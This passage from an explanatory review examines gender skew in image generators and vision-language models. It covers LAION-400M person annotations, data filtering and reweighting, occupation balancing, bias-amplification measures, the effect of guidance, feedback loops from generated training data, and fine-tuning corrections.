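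### Two hundred million people in LAION-400M

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) did the counting for an entire collection of images and captions in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. LAION distributes links to the images, and because some links no longer worked, the researchers recovered 376 million image-caption pairs, about 91 percent of the original.

They first ran a program that draws a box around each person it detects, which gave 277 million boxes. They discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because software and people no longer agreed reliably on gender below that size. That left about 200 million boxes in 107.5 million pictures.

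To label the boxes, they had three AI models sort a sample of 3 million into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". They then selected 100,000 boxes on which the models agreed, 25,000 for each label, though for some of the "mixed" boxes agreement between two models was enough. They trained a classifier on these boxes and used it to label all 200 million.

The classifier gave the expected label for 97 percent of the boxes the researchers had held back for testing, and for 95 and 90 percent of the people in two other labelled datasets. Two people also labelled 648 pictures by eye. They never chose the opposite gender to the classifier's, but they sometimes chose "unclear" where the classifier had picked a gender. The researchers also found that the classifier sometimes relied on clothing when most of the person was hidden. The boxes were less accurate. In a check of 200 pictures, 10 percent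 had a box around something that wasn't a person, and 7.5 percent lacked a box for at least one person.

About 42 percent of the boxes showed men and 35 percent showed women, with the rest mixed or unclear. Girrbach and colleagues think this imbalance explains why CLIP models treat men as the default gender. It cannot fully explain how image generators behave, since Stable Diffusion XL drew mostly women when Weinmann and colleagues asked it for a "person". A generator's response to a word depends on the training pictures paired with that word, so the useful figure is the share of women in the pictures for each occupation.

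### What the data predict about the models

Girrbach and colleagues calculated this share for more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, mostly from the list of occupations and social roles that Guilbeault and colleagues had used for image search. For each word, they found the captions that contained it, kept the pictures that showed only women or only men, and worked out the share showing women. They left out words that appeared fewer than 100 times.

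They then generated pictures for each word with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, aiming for 100 pictures of a single person from each model, and fitted a straight line:

share of women generated ≈ a + b × share of women in the training data

The two shares had a correlation of 0.80 for both models, and the line accounted for 63 to 64 percent of the variation between words (R²). CLIP doesn't generate pictures, so the researchers measured whether it placed a word closer to pictures of women or of men. For CLIP, the line accounted for 57 to 71 percent of the variation, depending on which pictures they used.

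Girrbach and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the data predict 60 to 70 percent of the gender bias in the models. This figure is R², which measures how well the data predict which words produce more women than others, not how much of the shortfall of women the data cause. If a model drew every occupation with 20 percentage points fewer women than its training data, the line would fit perfectly and R² would be 100 percent, even though the model itself had added a large skew.

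Predictions for individual occupations are also less accurate than one might expect from an R² of 64 percent. Knowing the training data reduces the typical error by only about 40 percent, to √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6 of what it would be if one guessed the average share for every word.

Using a curve instead of a straight line improves the fit by only one to three percentage points, so the shape of the line is not the main source of the remaining variation. Some of that variation may come from indirect links between words. If captions about welders often mention machinery, and other pictures of machinery mostly show men, a model may associate welding with men even if its pictures of welders are evenly split.

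Differences between the data analysed and the data used to train the models could also have weakened the fit. Stable Diffusion learned from parts of the larger LAION-5B rather than from LAION-400M, though the researchers expected the two to be similar. It also used a text encoder that OpenAI had trained on data it never released. On the other hand, shared labelling errors could have made the fit look closer than it is. One of the three AI models that supplied labels for training the classifier also labelled the generated pictures, so any stereotype in its labelling would affect both sets of labels.

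Even a perfect fit would not show that these pictures caused the skew. LAION collected them before anyone trained Stable Diffusion on them, so the model cannot have influenced the data, but both could reflect a wider pattern. Photographs across the web show more male than female surgeons, and a generator trained on a different web collection would probably also match the shares in LAION-400M fairly well. The fit makes the common explanation more believable, particularly because researchers understand how training would produce such a link, but testing whether the data cause the skew requires changing the data.

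Outsiders cannot repeat even the correlational study for most commercial generators. In 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, a document about the safety of its image models, described the training data as public internet material, information from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. This description is too general to show, for example, how many of the surgeons in the data are women.

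### How a filter for sexual images removed women

OpenAI ran an experiment of this kind in 2022, while preparing the data for DALL-E 2. It had built software to remove sexual and violent images from the data. To check the effect, it trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with identical settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that for the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on the full data drew more men than women, while the model trained on the filtered data drew almost only men.

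OpenAI suggested two reasons why its filter might remove more pictures of women than of men. Web pictures may sexualise women more often, so even an accurate filter would have this effect. The filter could also be biased and flag harmless pictures of women. OpenAI had set it to catch nearly everything that broke the company's rules, even if that meant false alarms. It removed about 5 percent of the data, and most of what it removed did not break the rules.

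The captions showed the same pattern. After filtering, the word "woman" was 14 percent less frequent and "man" 6 percent less frequent. If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would have made up about 48 percent of their combined uses afterwards. That shift seems too small to explain why women almost disappeared from the pictures of CEOs. The filter may have removed a larger share of the women in CEO-related pictures, or the model may have exaggerated a modest change. The two possibilities are hard to tell apart because OpenAI published no counts for CEOs in either the data or the generated pictures.

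To undo the effect, OpenAI gave more weight to the kinds of pictures that the filter had thinned out. A picture with a weight of 2 counts in training as if it appeared twice. OpenAI trained a small classifier to guess whether a picture came from the full or the filtered data, with equal numbers of both to learn from. It then gave each remaining picture this weight:

weight = probability that it came from the full data / probability that it came from the filtered data

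If the classifier gives a picture a 0.8 probability of coming from the full data, its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier simple so that it would recognise broad types of picture that had become rarer. A more powerful one might have learned exactly which pictures the filter removes.

Suppose the full data contain 1,000 pictures of CEOs, 800 men and 200 women, and the filter removes 40 men and 80 women. Women then make up 120 of the remaining 880 pictures, or 13.6 percent instead of 20. If the classifier recognises only this difference, each woman gets a weight of 20 / 13.6 ≈ 1.47 and each man a weight of 80 / 86.4 ≈ 0.93. The 120 women now count as 176 pictures and the 760 men as 704, so women are back at 20 percent. The method restores the original share, even if that share was skewed. OpenAI called correcting the original data a harder problem and did not attempt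 it here.

When OpenAI trained the filtered model further with these weights, its pictures became much more like those of the model trained on the full data, at least for the examples the company had noticed. With each caption counted by its weight, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within 1 percent of their original values. OpenAI changed the data and then largely reversed the change, and the pictures changed accordingly both times. This is better evidence of cause than a correlation would be, but it comes from GLIDE rather than DALL-E 2, and from the company's own description of a few prompts.

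For its next generator, OpenAI also loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the worst material. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) says this was partly to reduce the model's bias against drawing women. Without further correction, DALL-E 3 tended to draw people who were white, young and female. The looser filters may have contributed to this, but OpenAI changed other parts of the system too. The finding also concerns pictures of people in general, so it doesn't show that DALL-E 3 drew more female surgeons.

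### Balancing the data by occupation

A developer who wants equal numbers of women and men has to go further than restoring the original data. An even split across the whole collection is not enough, as a made-up set of 200 pictures shows:

| | Male surgeons | Female surgeons | Male nurses | Female nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Weight | 0.56 | 5 | 5 | 0.56 |
| Pictures × weight | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

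The set already contains 100 women and 100 men, so balancing gender overall would change nothing. A model could still learn that surgeons are men and nurses are women. The weights in the table remove the link between gender and occupation by balancing each occupation separately.

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, tested such balancing on a large scale at Google DeepMind. They trained more than 150 models of the CLIP type, most of them on a billion captioned web pictures. Their algorithm looks for weights that satisfy a condition for every occupation. In simplified form, with an even split as the target, it is:

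sum of q × (s − 0.5) × y = 0

Here q is a picture's weight, s is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and y is 1 if the picture belongs to the occupation and 0 if it doesn't. Each picture of a woman in the occupation adds half its weight to the sum, and each picture of a man subtracts half its weight, so the sum is zero when the pictures of women and the pictures of men have equal total weight. A similar condition balances gender across the whole collection. The researchers used the weights to decide which pictures to keep, and could meet both conditions, within a small tolerance, while keeping 90 percent of the data.

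To measure a model's default gender, they compared how strongly it matched 8,000 varied pictures from a standard test collection to "man" and to "woman". To measure its associations with jobs, they used pictures of women and men and checked whether it linked an occupation's name more strongly to one gender. Balancing the training data reduced both biases. Training on more of the original data did not reduce the default preference, and it strengthened the associations between gender and occupation.

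The size of the improvement is clearest in a later test with SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP. The researchers gave the model a randomly chosen picture of a woman and one of a man, and asked which showed, for example, a nurse. For the occupation with the strongest association, the model chose one gender about 69 percent of the time after ordinary training, a difference of 38.8 percentage points between the two genders. After training on balanced data, it chose that gender about 65 percent of the time, a difference of 29.9 points. In two other sets of pictures, the difference fell from 38.2 to 33.7 points and from 28.4 to 20.5.

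Balancing therefore removed between an eighth and a little over a quarter of the strongest association. This is a modest reduction, given that the labelled link between gender and occupation in the balanced data was supposed to be close to zero. The common explanation is partly right, since changing the data changed the model, but counting women and men for each job evidently misses much of what a model learns about gender.

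Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suspected that a model might associate pilots with men indirectly, because a cockpit looks like machinery and machinery appears with men elsewhere in the data. So in some versions they also balanced gender against a list of related things, such as computers and briefcases, that a language model had suggested. This helped with the default gender, particularly in models trained on a lot of data, but in the smaller CLIP models the associations with occupations were worse than with simple balancing. The researchers think the algorithm could not meet so many conditions at once. The SigLIP test also used the longer list, so simple balancing might have worked better there, but they did not report that comparison.

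When the researchers used balanced data for only the last tenth of training, the model's default gender became much more balanced. Its associations between gender and occupation, however, depended on how long it had trained on balanced data, regardless of whether that training came early or late. Developers who want to weaken the link between surgeons and men would therefore do better to balance the data from the start than only at the end.

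Balancing the data made the models better at recognising objects but worse at matching pictures to captions, because the algorithm had removed more pictures with people in them than without. When the researchers first removed pictures with poorly matching captions and used SigLIP, the balanced model did slightly better than the unbalanced one on both kinds of task. On one standard test, it found the right caption among its top five guesses 87.1 percent of the time, compared with 86.0 percent for the unbalanced model.

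None of these models generates images, but CLIP and similar models have served as text encoders in image generators. A more balanced encoder could help, though the rest of the generator would still learn from its own training data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing the data is worthwhile but insufficient, and recommend combining it with corrections during and after training. Smith and colleagues note that retraining a generator from scratch is often too expensive, and that carefully selecting data may leave a model less able to handle unfamiliar requests.

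### Few pictures and uncertain labels

Weighting adds no new pictures to the collection. In the table above, the ten female surgeons together carry as much weight as the ninety men. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights, which gives 36 for the 100 surgeons. For estimating averages, the balanced set is therefore only as informative as 36 equally weighted pictures. Balancing the set by deleting pictures of men instead would leave 20 pictures, ten of each gender.

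If those ten women all have grey hair or stand in the same operating theatre, the model may learn to show female surgeons that way, and it could even copy the pictures. OpenAI found that the training pictures an earlier model reproduced had many near-duplicates in the data. Giving a picture a large weight has much the same effect as duplicating it, so a developer who raises the weight of a few rare pictures risks the same problem.

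Large collections contain more than ten female surgeons, but they still have too few pictures of women in less common jobs. More than a quarter of the 3,710 words that Girrbach and colleagues started with appeared in fewer than 100 captions in LAION-400M. If a job appears 80 times and a tenth of its pictures show women, a developer has only eight pictures of women, and even fewer of women of a particular age or ethnic group.

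Labelling errors distort the balance most in these small groups. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5 percent of each gender, which is within the range Girrbach and colleagues found for their classifier. Among the 100 surgeons, it would label 14 as women on average, but 4.5 of those would be men. Weights that balance the labels would then give the actual women about 34 percent of the total weight instead of 50, although a developer who checked the result with the same classifier would see a perfect balance.

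Real errors may be less evenly spread. If a classifier relies on clothing when a face is hidden, it may label a woman in surgical dress as a man and a man in a nurse's tunic as a woman, and these are the people whose pictures the developer needs most. And if the only labels are "female" and "male", no set of weights can increase the number of non-binary people in the pictures. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suggest testing their method on data in which people have stated their own identity, but such datasets are tiny compared with the web.

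### Larger collections and synthetic pictures

Collecting more web pictures does not by itself remove occupational gender stereotypes. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained SigLIP models on 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs, using the same amount of computing for each. The largest collection made the models better at recognising places and objects from poorer and less photographed parts of the world, but it did not change which gender they defaulted to or how they associated gender with occupation.

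This is to be expected, because the smaller collections were random samples of the largest one, so the share of women among surgeons should have been about the same in all three. A collection ten times larger would include about ten times as many female surgeons, but also ten times as many male ones. The extra pictures of women would still help a developer who balanced the data afterwards, because they would add variety and each would need no more weight than before.

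The collections in this study differed only in size, but real collections differ in other ways too, and models trained on a larger one can be more biased. Girrbach and colleagues cite an audit by Al Sahili and colleagues that found a stronger gender and racial skew in CLIP models trained on LAION's 2-billion-pair collection than in those trained on the 400-million-pair one.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 publicly available CLIP-type models. One task was to tell whether celebrities had blond hair, which models often get wrong for blond men because most blond people in such pictures are women. Models trained on more data tended to do better for the group they classified least accurately (a correlation of 0.57), but among models that differed only in size, the larger ones did slightly worse on average.

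The two studies measure different things. A model can classify a blond man's hair color correctly or incorrectly, and more examples may teach it to rely on the hair rather than the person's gender. A surgeon requested in a neutral prompt has no correct gender. A larger collection could therefore help a generator draw a convincing male nurse when a user asks for one, but still leave it drawing only women when the user doesn't specify a gender. Sarridis and colleagues did not test occupations or image generators, so this is a guess.

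Synthetic pictures, made by another image generator, could fill gaps in the pictures available on the web. A developer could request 10,000 female surgeons of different ages and add the results to the training data, with the wording of each request as the label. Some companies do train on synthetic data. Taylor and colleagues quote Stability AI's description of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which mentions "synthetic data" but not what it depicts or why it was used. When Vandewiele and colleagues tested the model, plain requests for a hospital director still produced almost only men, so the synthetic data had not made the model balanced.

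The result would depend on how the developer worded the prompts. Neutral prompts would mostly add male surgeons and female nurses. Prompts that specify gender would correct the numbers but could introduce the differences in pose that Chakraborty and colleagues found. A new model trained on thousands of such pictures would get as many female surgeons as male ones, but the men would be operating and the women looking at the camera.

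## Whether models exaggerate the skew in their data

If 10 percent of the surgeons in the training pictures are women and a generator draws women 10 percent of the time, it has copied the skew in its data. If it draws women only 5 percent of the time, it has made the skew worse. The amount it adds is its data amplification, in percentage points:

data amplification = |share of women generated − 50| − |share of women in the training images − 50|

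For the second generator, this gives |5 − 50| − |10 − 50| = 45 − 40 = 5 points. A negative result would mean the generated pictures are closer to an even split than the data are.

This formula does not use labour statistics. Women make up 22 percent of American surgeons, so the generator that copies its data has a workforce gap of −12 points but a data amplification of zero. Some researchers, such as Gupta and Brown, also use the word "amplification" for the workforce gap. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) point out that a comparison with real-world statistics cannot show whether a model amplified or replicated the bias in its data.

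The formula misses some changes. If women are 60 percent of the teachers in the data and 40 percent of the generated ones, the amplification is zero, although the majority has switched from women to men. A job with 98 percent men in the data can score at most 2 points, even if every generated worker is a man.

### A measure that began with picture recognition

The measure comes from research on software that labels pictures. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied a program that had learned to identify the activity in a picture and the person doing it. Women were 66 percent of the people cooking in the training pictures but 84 percent in the program's labels for new pictures, an amplification of 18 points. The average amplification was 5 points across 212 activities, and 7.2 points for activities in which one gender already appeared in more than 70 percent of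 the training pictures. In a second task, naming objects, the average was 3.6 points.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, reanalysed the object labels and found several problems with the measure. Men were 56 percent of the people pictured with ovens but about 71 percent of the people in the whole collection, so ovens were linked to women. The measure counted ovens as a male object because most people pictured with them were men. When the program labelled even fewer people near ovens as men, the measure recorded a reduction in bias, although the link to women had become stronger.

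They also found that the program labelled 75.6 percent of people as men, when the true figure was 71.2 percent. After they adjusted its cut-off to correct the overall share, the average amplification fell from 4.0 points to 0.1. Nearly all of the amplification had come from a general tendency to answer "man", which inflated the figures for objects that already appeared mostly with men. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, add that some measures of this type fail when the data are balanced, and that others cannot detect when a model reduces a bias.

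Some of these problems matter less for image generators. A recognition program can get both the object and the person wrong, and the measure does not separate the two kinds of error. With a generator, the user names the occupation, so only the gender has to be counted. A general tendency to draw men would still distort the results, making the skew look amplified in male-dominated jobs and reduced in female-dominated ones.

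### Why a generator should not exaggerate

A recognition program has to give one answer for each picture. If most cooks in its training data are women, "woman" is the best guess for someone at a stove whose face it cannot make out, and a program that always guesses this way will label too many cooks as women.

Researchers who compared image generators with their training data repeatedly found more skew in the output than in the data. In principle, a generator can match the proportions in its data because it can draw different pictures for the same prompt. While the image is still mostly noise, the most accurate prediction for "surgeon" is a blend of all the surgeons in the training data, weighted by how common they are, and the random starting noise pushes each picture toward a man or a woman. If the predictions are accurate and the steps are small enough, a model trained on data in which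 10 percent of surgeons are women should draw a woman one time in ten.

### Captions that mention gender

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, looked for the source of this extra skew in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, two early models whose training data are public. They chose 62 occupations and four neutral prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 pictures for each combination. For comparison, they randomly selected 500 training pictures for each occupation whose captions named that occupation. In both sets, they kept only pictures with a single face whose gender CLIP could label with at least 90 percent confidence.

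The average amplification in version 1.4 was 12.57 points. But the prompts never mentioned gender, while 59.5 percent of the training captions did. Caption writers mentioned gender more often when the person's gender was unusual for the job. Among the training pictures of mechanics, the captions stated the gender of 68 percent of the women and only 30 percent of the men.

This affects what the model learns about the word "mechanic" on its own. Suppose 20 of 100 mechanics in the data are women. At these rates, about 6 of the women and 56 of the men have captions that leave gender out. Women are then only about 10 percent of the mechanics with captions like "a mechanic in a garage", compared with 20 percent of all mechanics in the data. A neutral prompt resembles these captions, so a model that copies its data perfectly should draw about 10 percent women.

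Seshadri and colleagues found that the measured amplification for engineers depended on which training pictures were used for comparison. Women made up 25 percent of all the training pictures of engineers, 40 percent of those whose captions stated a gender and 10 percent of those whose captions did not. They also made up 10 percent of the engineers the model generated. The amplification is therefore |10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 15 points compared with all the training pictures, but |10 − 50| − |10 − 50| = 0 compared with those whose captions omit gender.

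Captions and prompts also differed in meaning. For example, captions with the word "president" often referred to the head of a company or a club, while the model usually drew a head of state. So the researchers also used text-similarity software to pick the 500 captions per occupation that were closest to each prompt. The table shows the average amplification in version 1.4, in percentage points, for each choice of training pictures.

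| Training pictures compared | All four prompts | "A photo of the face of…" | "A portrait photo of…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any caption that names the job | 12.57 | 10.24 | 17.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 | 6.49 | 13.58 |
| Captions most like the prompt | 6.76 | 3.59 | 12.62 |
| Both conditions | 4.35 | 1.11 | 8.72 |

About two thirds of the apparent amplification disappeared once the captions resembled the prompts. With version 1.5, it similarly fell from 12.07 to 3.59 points. The remaining amplification was statistically significant for two of the four prompts, including the portrait prompt.

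The researchers also used the training captions themselves as prompts. The average amplification was then only 0.68 points, partly because many captions specified a gender, which the model drew correctly 98 percent of the time. For captions without gender words, amplification averaged 2.05 points, which is small but still significantly above zero.

These averages leave out occupations whose majority gender changed between the data and the output, and some of those changes may have been large. The text-similarity software may also have biases that affect which captions it picks. Neither problem seems likely to overturn the main finding, since just removing captions with gender words cut the amplification by 31 percent.

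The finding changes little for users. Someone who asks for an engineer still gets a woman only 10 percent of the time, from a model whose training pictures of engineers were 25 percent women. But it does affect how developers might correct the skew. Adding thousands of pictures captioned "female engineer" might teach the model to draw female engineers on request while barely changing what it draws for "engineer". Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble what users type. For example, a developer could delete the gender words from some captions, so that more pictures of women are captioned with only the job title.

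Newer models may have a different mismatch, because many of them learn from long captions written by another AI model, as in Zeng and colleagues' published recipe. If those captions nearly always say whether a person is a man or a woman, very few training examples resemble a neutral prompt, and those few could strongly influence the result.

### How guidance adds to the skew

The captions do not explain all of the amplification. Some of the rest may come from guidance, which exaggerates the differences between pictures generated from a prompt and pictures generated from a blank prompt. If surgeons are men more often than people in general are, guidance would exaggerate that difference too.

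If gender were the only feature involved, the effect would follow a simple rule. The odds of a woman are the share of women divided by the share of men:

odds with guidance = odds for a blank prompt × (odds for the prompt ÷ odds for a blank prompt)^s

Here s is the guidance setting, which is 1 when guidance is off (w = 0 in Ho and Salimans's formula). Suppose that with guidance off, a model draws women 50 percent of the time for a blank prompt and 20 percent of the time for "surgeon", and otherwise draws men. The share of women for "surgeon" falls to 6 percent at s = 2 and to 0.4 percent at s = 4. Real generators shift less than this because guidance acts on many features at once.

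Roos and colleagues tested whether generators exaggerate the skew in their data by training them on small collections with a known skew, including one of faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. A model's pictures could be less skewed than its data with weak guidance and few steps, but the same model's pictures were more skewed than its data with strong guidance. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for portraits of a lawyer and varied only the number of steps, the share of pictures showing the stereotypical gender rose with more steps, ranging from 94.9 to 98.7 percent. Picture quality stopped improving well before the skew stopped growing, so a user could use fewer steps to reduce the skew slightly without losing picture quality, but the difference would be barely noticeable.

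In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated the skew that comes from the model from that added by guidance. They began with a toy example in which handwritten digits stood for occupations and red and green for genders. The share of red in the training data ranged from 20 percent for one digit to 80 percent for another. With guidance off, the generated shares differed from these by about 2 percentage points, which supports the theoretical expectation that a generator without guidance roughly copies its data. The gap widened as guidance increased, and about two thirds of the change came between the two lowest settings.

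They then tested three image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and a version of FLUX.2, on 33 occupations at five guidance settings, with 300 pictures for each combination. With FLUX.2, an occupation's highest and lowest shares of women across the five settings differed by 15.9 percentage points on average. Many audits use only one guidance setting, so two audits of the same model could report noticeably different skews if they used different settings.

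Turning guidance off is not a practical solution, because picture quality suffers at the lowest settings.

#### Why men gain more than women

Stronger guidance did not always exaggerate the majority gender's share. Kim and colleagues compared the lowest and highest guidance settings for 25 occupations with US labour statistics, using four wordings for each occupation. On FLUX.2, stronger guidance increased the majority gender's share in 96 percent of cases for jobs done mostly by men, but in only 40 percent of cases for jobs done mostly by women. On Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were 75 and 71 percent.

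They trace the difference to the blank prompt. Guidance pushes a job towards women only if, with guidance off, the model draws women more often for that job than for a blank prompt. On FLUX.2, the tipping point was 63 percent women. Suppose the model draws 63 percent women for a blank prompt and 50 percent for "photographer" with guidance off. Guidance would then push photographers towards men, and by the simplified rule above, the share of women would fall from 50 to 17 percent at a guidance setting of 4.

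To test this explanation, Kim and colleagues shifted the blank prompt towards men. The tipping point moved to 50 percent, and the difference between male and female jobs narrowed. They suspect that developers may have caused the problem by adding more women to the training data, but cannot check because the companies have not published the data. If they are right, a model can draw more men at work because it draws more women in general. That would fit Stable Diffusion XL, which drew mostly women for "person" but mostly men in many jobs, though Kim and colleagues did not test it.

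#### Changing the blank prompt

The remedy in *Stay Fair!* uses the same mechanism. At every step, the software subtracts some of the prediction for the blank prompt. Without changing the model, Kim and colleagues shift the text encoder's numbers for the blank prompt slightly towards "male" or "female". If the blank prompt becomes more male, the software subtracts more of what makes a picture male, so the picture is more likely to show a woman. For each prompt, they search for the shift that keeps the share of women as steady as possible between the lowest and highest settings.

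On FLUX.2, this cut the average difference between settings from 15.9 to 8.4 points and the average skew score at each job's worst setting from 44.3 to 36.0, with almost no change in picture quality. It also made two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 more consistent. Other researchers had corrected both for gender skew, but the corrections weakened when users changed the guidance.

A skew score of 36 still means 86 percent of the pictures show one gender. The method is meant to stop guidance from adding to the skew, but it does not remove the skew the model learned from its data. If women make up 5 percent of the people a model draws with guidance off, a perfect version of the method would keep the share at 5 percent.

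Finding the right shift also requires generating many trial pictures for each prompt. A faster version makes ten trial pictures and looks up a suitable shift in a table. On Stable Diffusion 3, for prompts not in the table, it reduced the difference between settings from 9.9 to 8.6 points, while the full search reduced it to 7.8. Kim and colleagues warn that a badly estimated shift could make the skew worse.

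### When generated pictures become training data

People publish generated pictures on the web, where developers collect training data for their next models, so a small exaggeration could grow with each round. Suppose women are 20 percent of the surgeons in photographs, and the share in each model's pictures is one quarter lower than in its training data. If each new model learns only from the previous model's pictures, the share falls to 15 percent, then 11, and reaches about 1 percent after ten rounds. If photographs still make up half of each training set, the share in the generated pictures settles at 12 percent. If the models reproduce the share in their data exactly, it stays near 20 percent.

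*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) reaches the same two conditions by a more general mathematical argument: a bias stays stable if models closely reproduce the bias of their training data and if enough of the data still come from people. Guidance may break the first condition, because it makes the pictures more uniform than the data. Captions could also reduce the share of women. If people post generated pictures of engineers captioned "engineer" with no mention of gender, they add pictures with 10 percent women to a collection that had 25 percent, which lowers the overall share even if the model didn't exaggerate the skew.

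Some experiments have found that the skew grows. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained chains of models, each at least partly on the output of the one before. The chains of generators drifted towards the majority. In one experiment with a face dataset, where later models also learned from labels assigned by earlier ones, the minority group disappeared. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports a similar result for text. Language models trained repeatedly on their own output showed growing demographic gaps between professions, and the gaps widened before the usual measures of quality had got much worse, so a developer who monitors only quality could miss the change.

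Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, repeatedly trained an early Stable Diffusion model on its own pictures, using the same 1,000 captions each time. After ten rounds, they generated 100 pictures for each of ten occupations. The share of women had generally risen, which increased the skew in jobs where the model already drew mostly women and moved the pictures closer to an even split in jobs where it had drawn mostly men.

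Hu and colleagues noticed that the colours had also become more vivid with each round, and suspected that the model associated vivid colours with women. When they reduced the colour saturation after every round, most occupations moved back towards their original shares of women. Vivid colours might also have caused errors in the software that labelled gender, which would explain part of the drift. Either way, repeated training can change the share of women for reasons unrelated to stereotypes about work.

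Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, found that training on generated pictures did not consistently increase bias. They replaced 20 to 100 percent of the photographs in two collections with Stable Diffusion pictures made from the same captions, then trained CLIP-type models and captioning models on the results. In tests of how well the CLIP-type models found the right picture for a caption, the gap between women and men narrowed in one collection, while the gap between age groups widened. About half of the tests of these models showed no clear trend, and neither did the gender measures for captioning.

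The researchers suggest two reasons. The photographs may already have been as skewed as the pictures that replaced them, since one collection had more than twice as many pictures of men as of women. Stable Diffusion also often blurred faces, which left less gender information to learn from. Better generators blur fewer faces, so that protection may not last.

The number of training rounds probably explains much of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues added generated pictures only once, so an exaggeration could not build up, whereas the other researchers trained each model on the output of the last. Chen and colleagues also used fewer than 3 million pictures and did not train a new image generator, so their result gives limited reassurance about the share of women a future generator would draw for "surgeon".

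Developers can slow such a loop by keeping generated material out of their training data. *Data Feedback Loops* mentions that Google researchers began watermarking the output of a translation model so they could avoid training on it later. Wyllie and colleagues instead kept the generated data but chose each batch of training examples so that it represented all the groups. In their simulations, this reduced the unfair effects of the loop. However, it requires group labels for the training examples, with the same risk of error as any other attempt to balance the data.

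## Correcting the model or the way it generates

A developer can also change the finished generator instead of the training data. The guidance remedy in *Stay Fair!* does this, but it only stops guidance from adding to the skew. Other researchers have tried to remove the skew the model has already learned by pushing each picture towards a chosen gender as it forms, training the model further, or altering the text encoder's output. Most aim for equal numbers of women and men and report the gap between the two shares, which is twice the skew score.

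### Steering one picture at a time

*Fair Diffusion* describes an early method that needs no further training. The software checks whether the prompt contains an occupation from a prepared table. If it does, the software tosses a coin to choose a gender for that picture. At every denoising step, the network then makes extra predictions for the phrases "female person" and "male person". If the coin chose a woman, the software combines them roughly like this:

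new prediction = usual guided prediction + effect of "female person" − effect of "male person"

For a man, the signs are reversed. The software starts from the same random noise as before, so the background and pose usually change little.

Suppose a model's next 100 pictures of surgeons would show 3 women and 97 men, and the target is 50 women. The coin assigns about 50 pictures to each gender, regardless of whom they would have shown. On average, this changes 48 or 49 of the men to women and one or two of the women to men. If the steering always works, the result will usually be between 40 and 60 women. If it fails in a fifth of the pictures whose gender it has to change, the average falls to about 41.

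The researchers tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 150 occupations, which they split into jobs where the model drew mostly men and jobs where it drew mostly women. After steering, the median share of women was between 46 and 54 percent in both groups, though some jobs were still outside that range. "Dishwasher" was especially difficult, partly because the word also means a machine.

A later test was much less favourable. *LightFair* (2025), which presents a competing method, measured an average skew score of 39.5 with this steering and 36.5 without it. The paper suggests that the steering over-corrected. But a fair coin decides the direction for each picture, so about half are steered each way, and a skew that large can arise only if the steering often fails in at least one direction. The two tests also used different prompts and possibly different settings.

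### Training towards a target for the whole batch

A table of occupations is no help with a job that nobody has put in it. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, instead trained the model itself to produce a chosen mix. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, and theirs repeats these steps:

1. The model generates a batch of pictures for one prompt, and a classifier estimates how likely each face is to be a man's or a woman's.
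2. The software randomly draws one gender per picture from the target mix.
3. It assigns these genders to the pictures in the way that changes the classifier's estimates least.
4. It works out which gender each picture would receive most often over many such draws, and ignores pictures for which the answer is too uncertain.
5. It adjusts the model so that the remaining pictures move towards their assigned genders. Further penalties keep the faces realistic and the pictures close to what the original model made from the same noise.

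With the same 100 surgeons, the software could ignore any picture whose assigned gender is less than 80 percent certain. The 3 women would stay women. The 43 men whom the classifier rates least masculine would get the target "woman", 46 others would stay men, and the software would ignore the 8 in between. Unlike the coin flip, this method never gives one of the few women the target "man".

The batch calculation happens only during training. Afterwards, the model generates each picture independently, so the number of women in a set of 100 new pictures of surgeons would still vary by about 10 either side of the average. Users benefit because the corrected model needs no table of jobs and takes no extra time per picture.

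Learning from finished pictures is difficult because the network runs many times to make each one. To adjust the network's numbers, the software has to trace their effect on the final picture through every step, and these effects multiply until they hide the useful signal. When Shen and colleagues calculated the effects exactly, the model learned nothing in 1,000 rounds. Training worked once they ignored how each step affects the later ones.

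They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. The average skew score fell from 33.5 to 11.5, and the pictures matched their prompts as well as before. The real improvement may be slightly larger, because with 60 pictures per occupation, even a perfectly balanced generator would score about 5 by chance.

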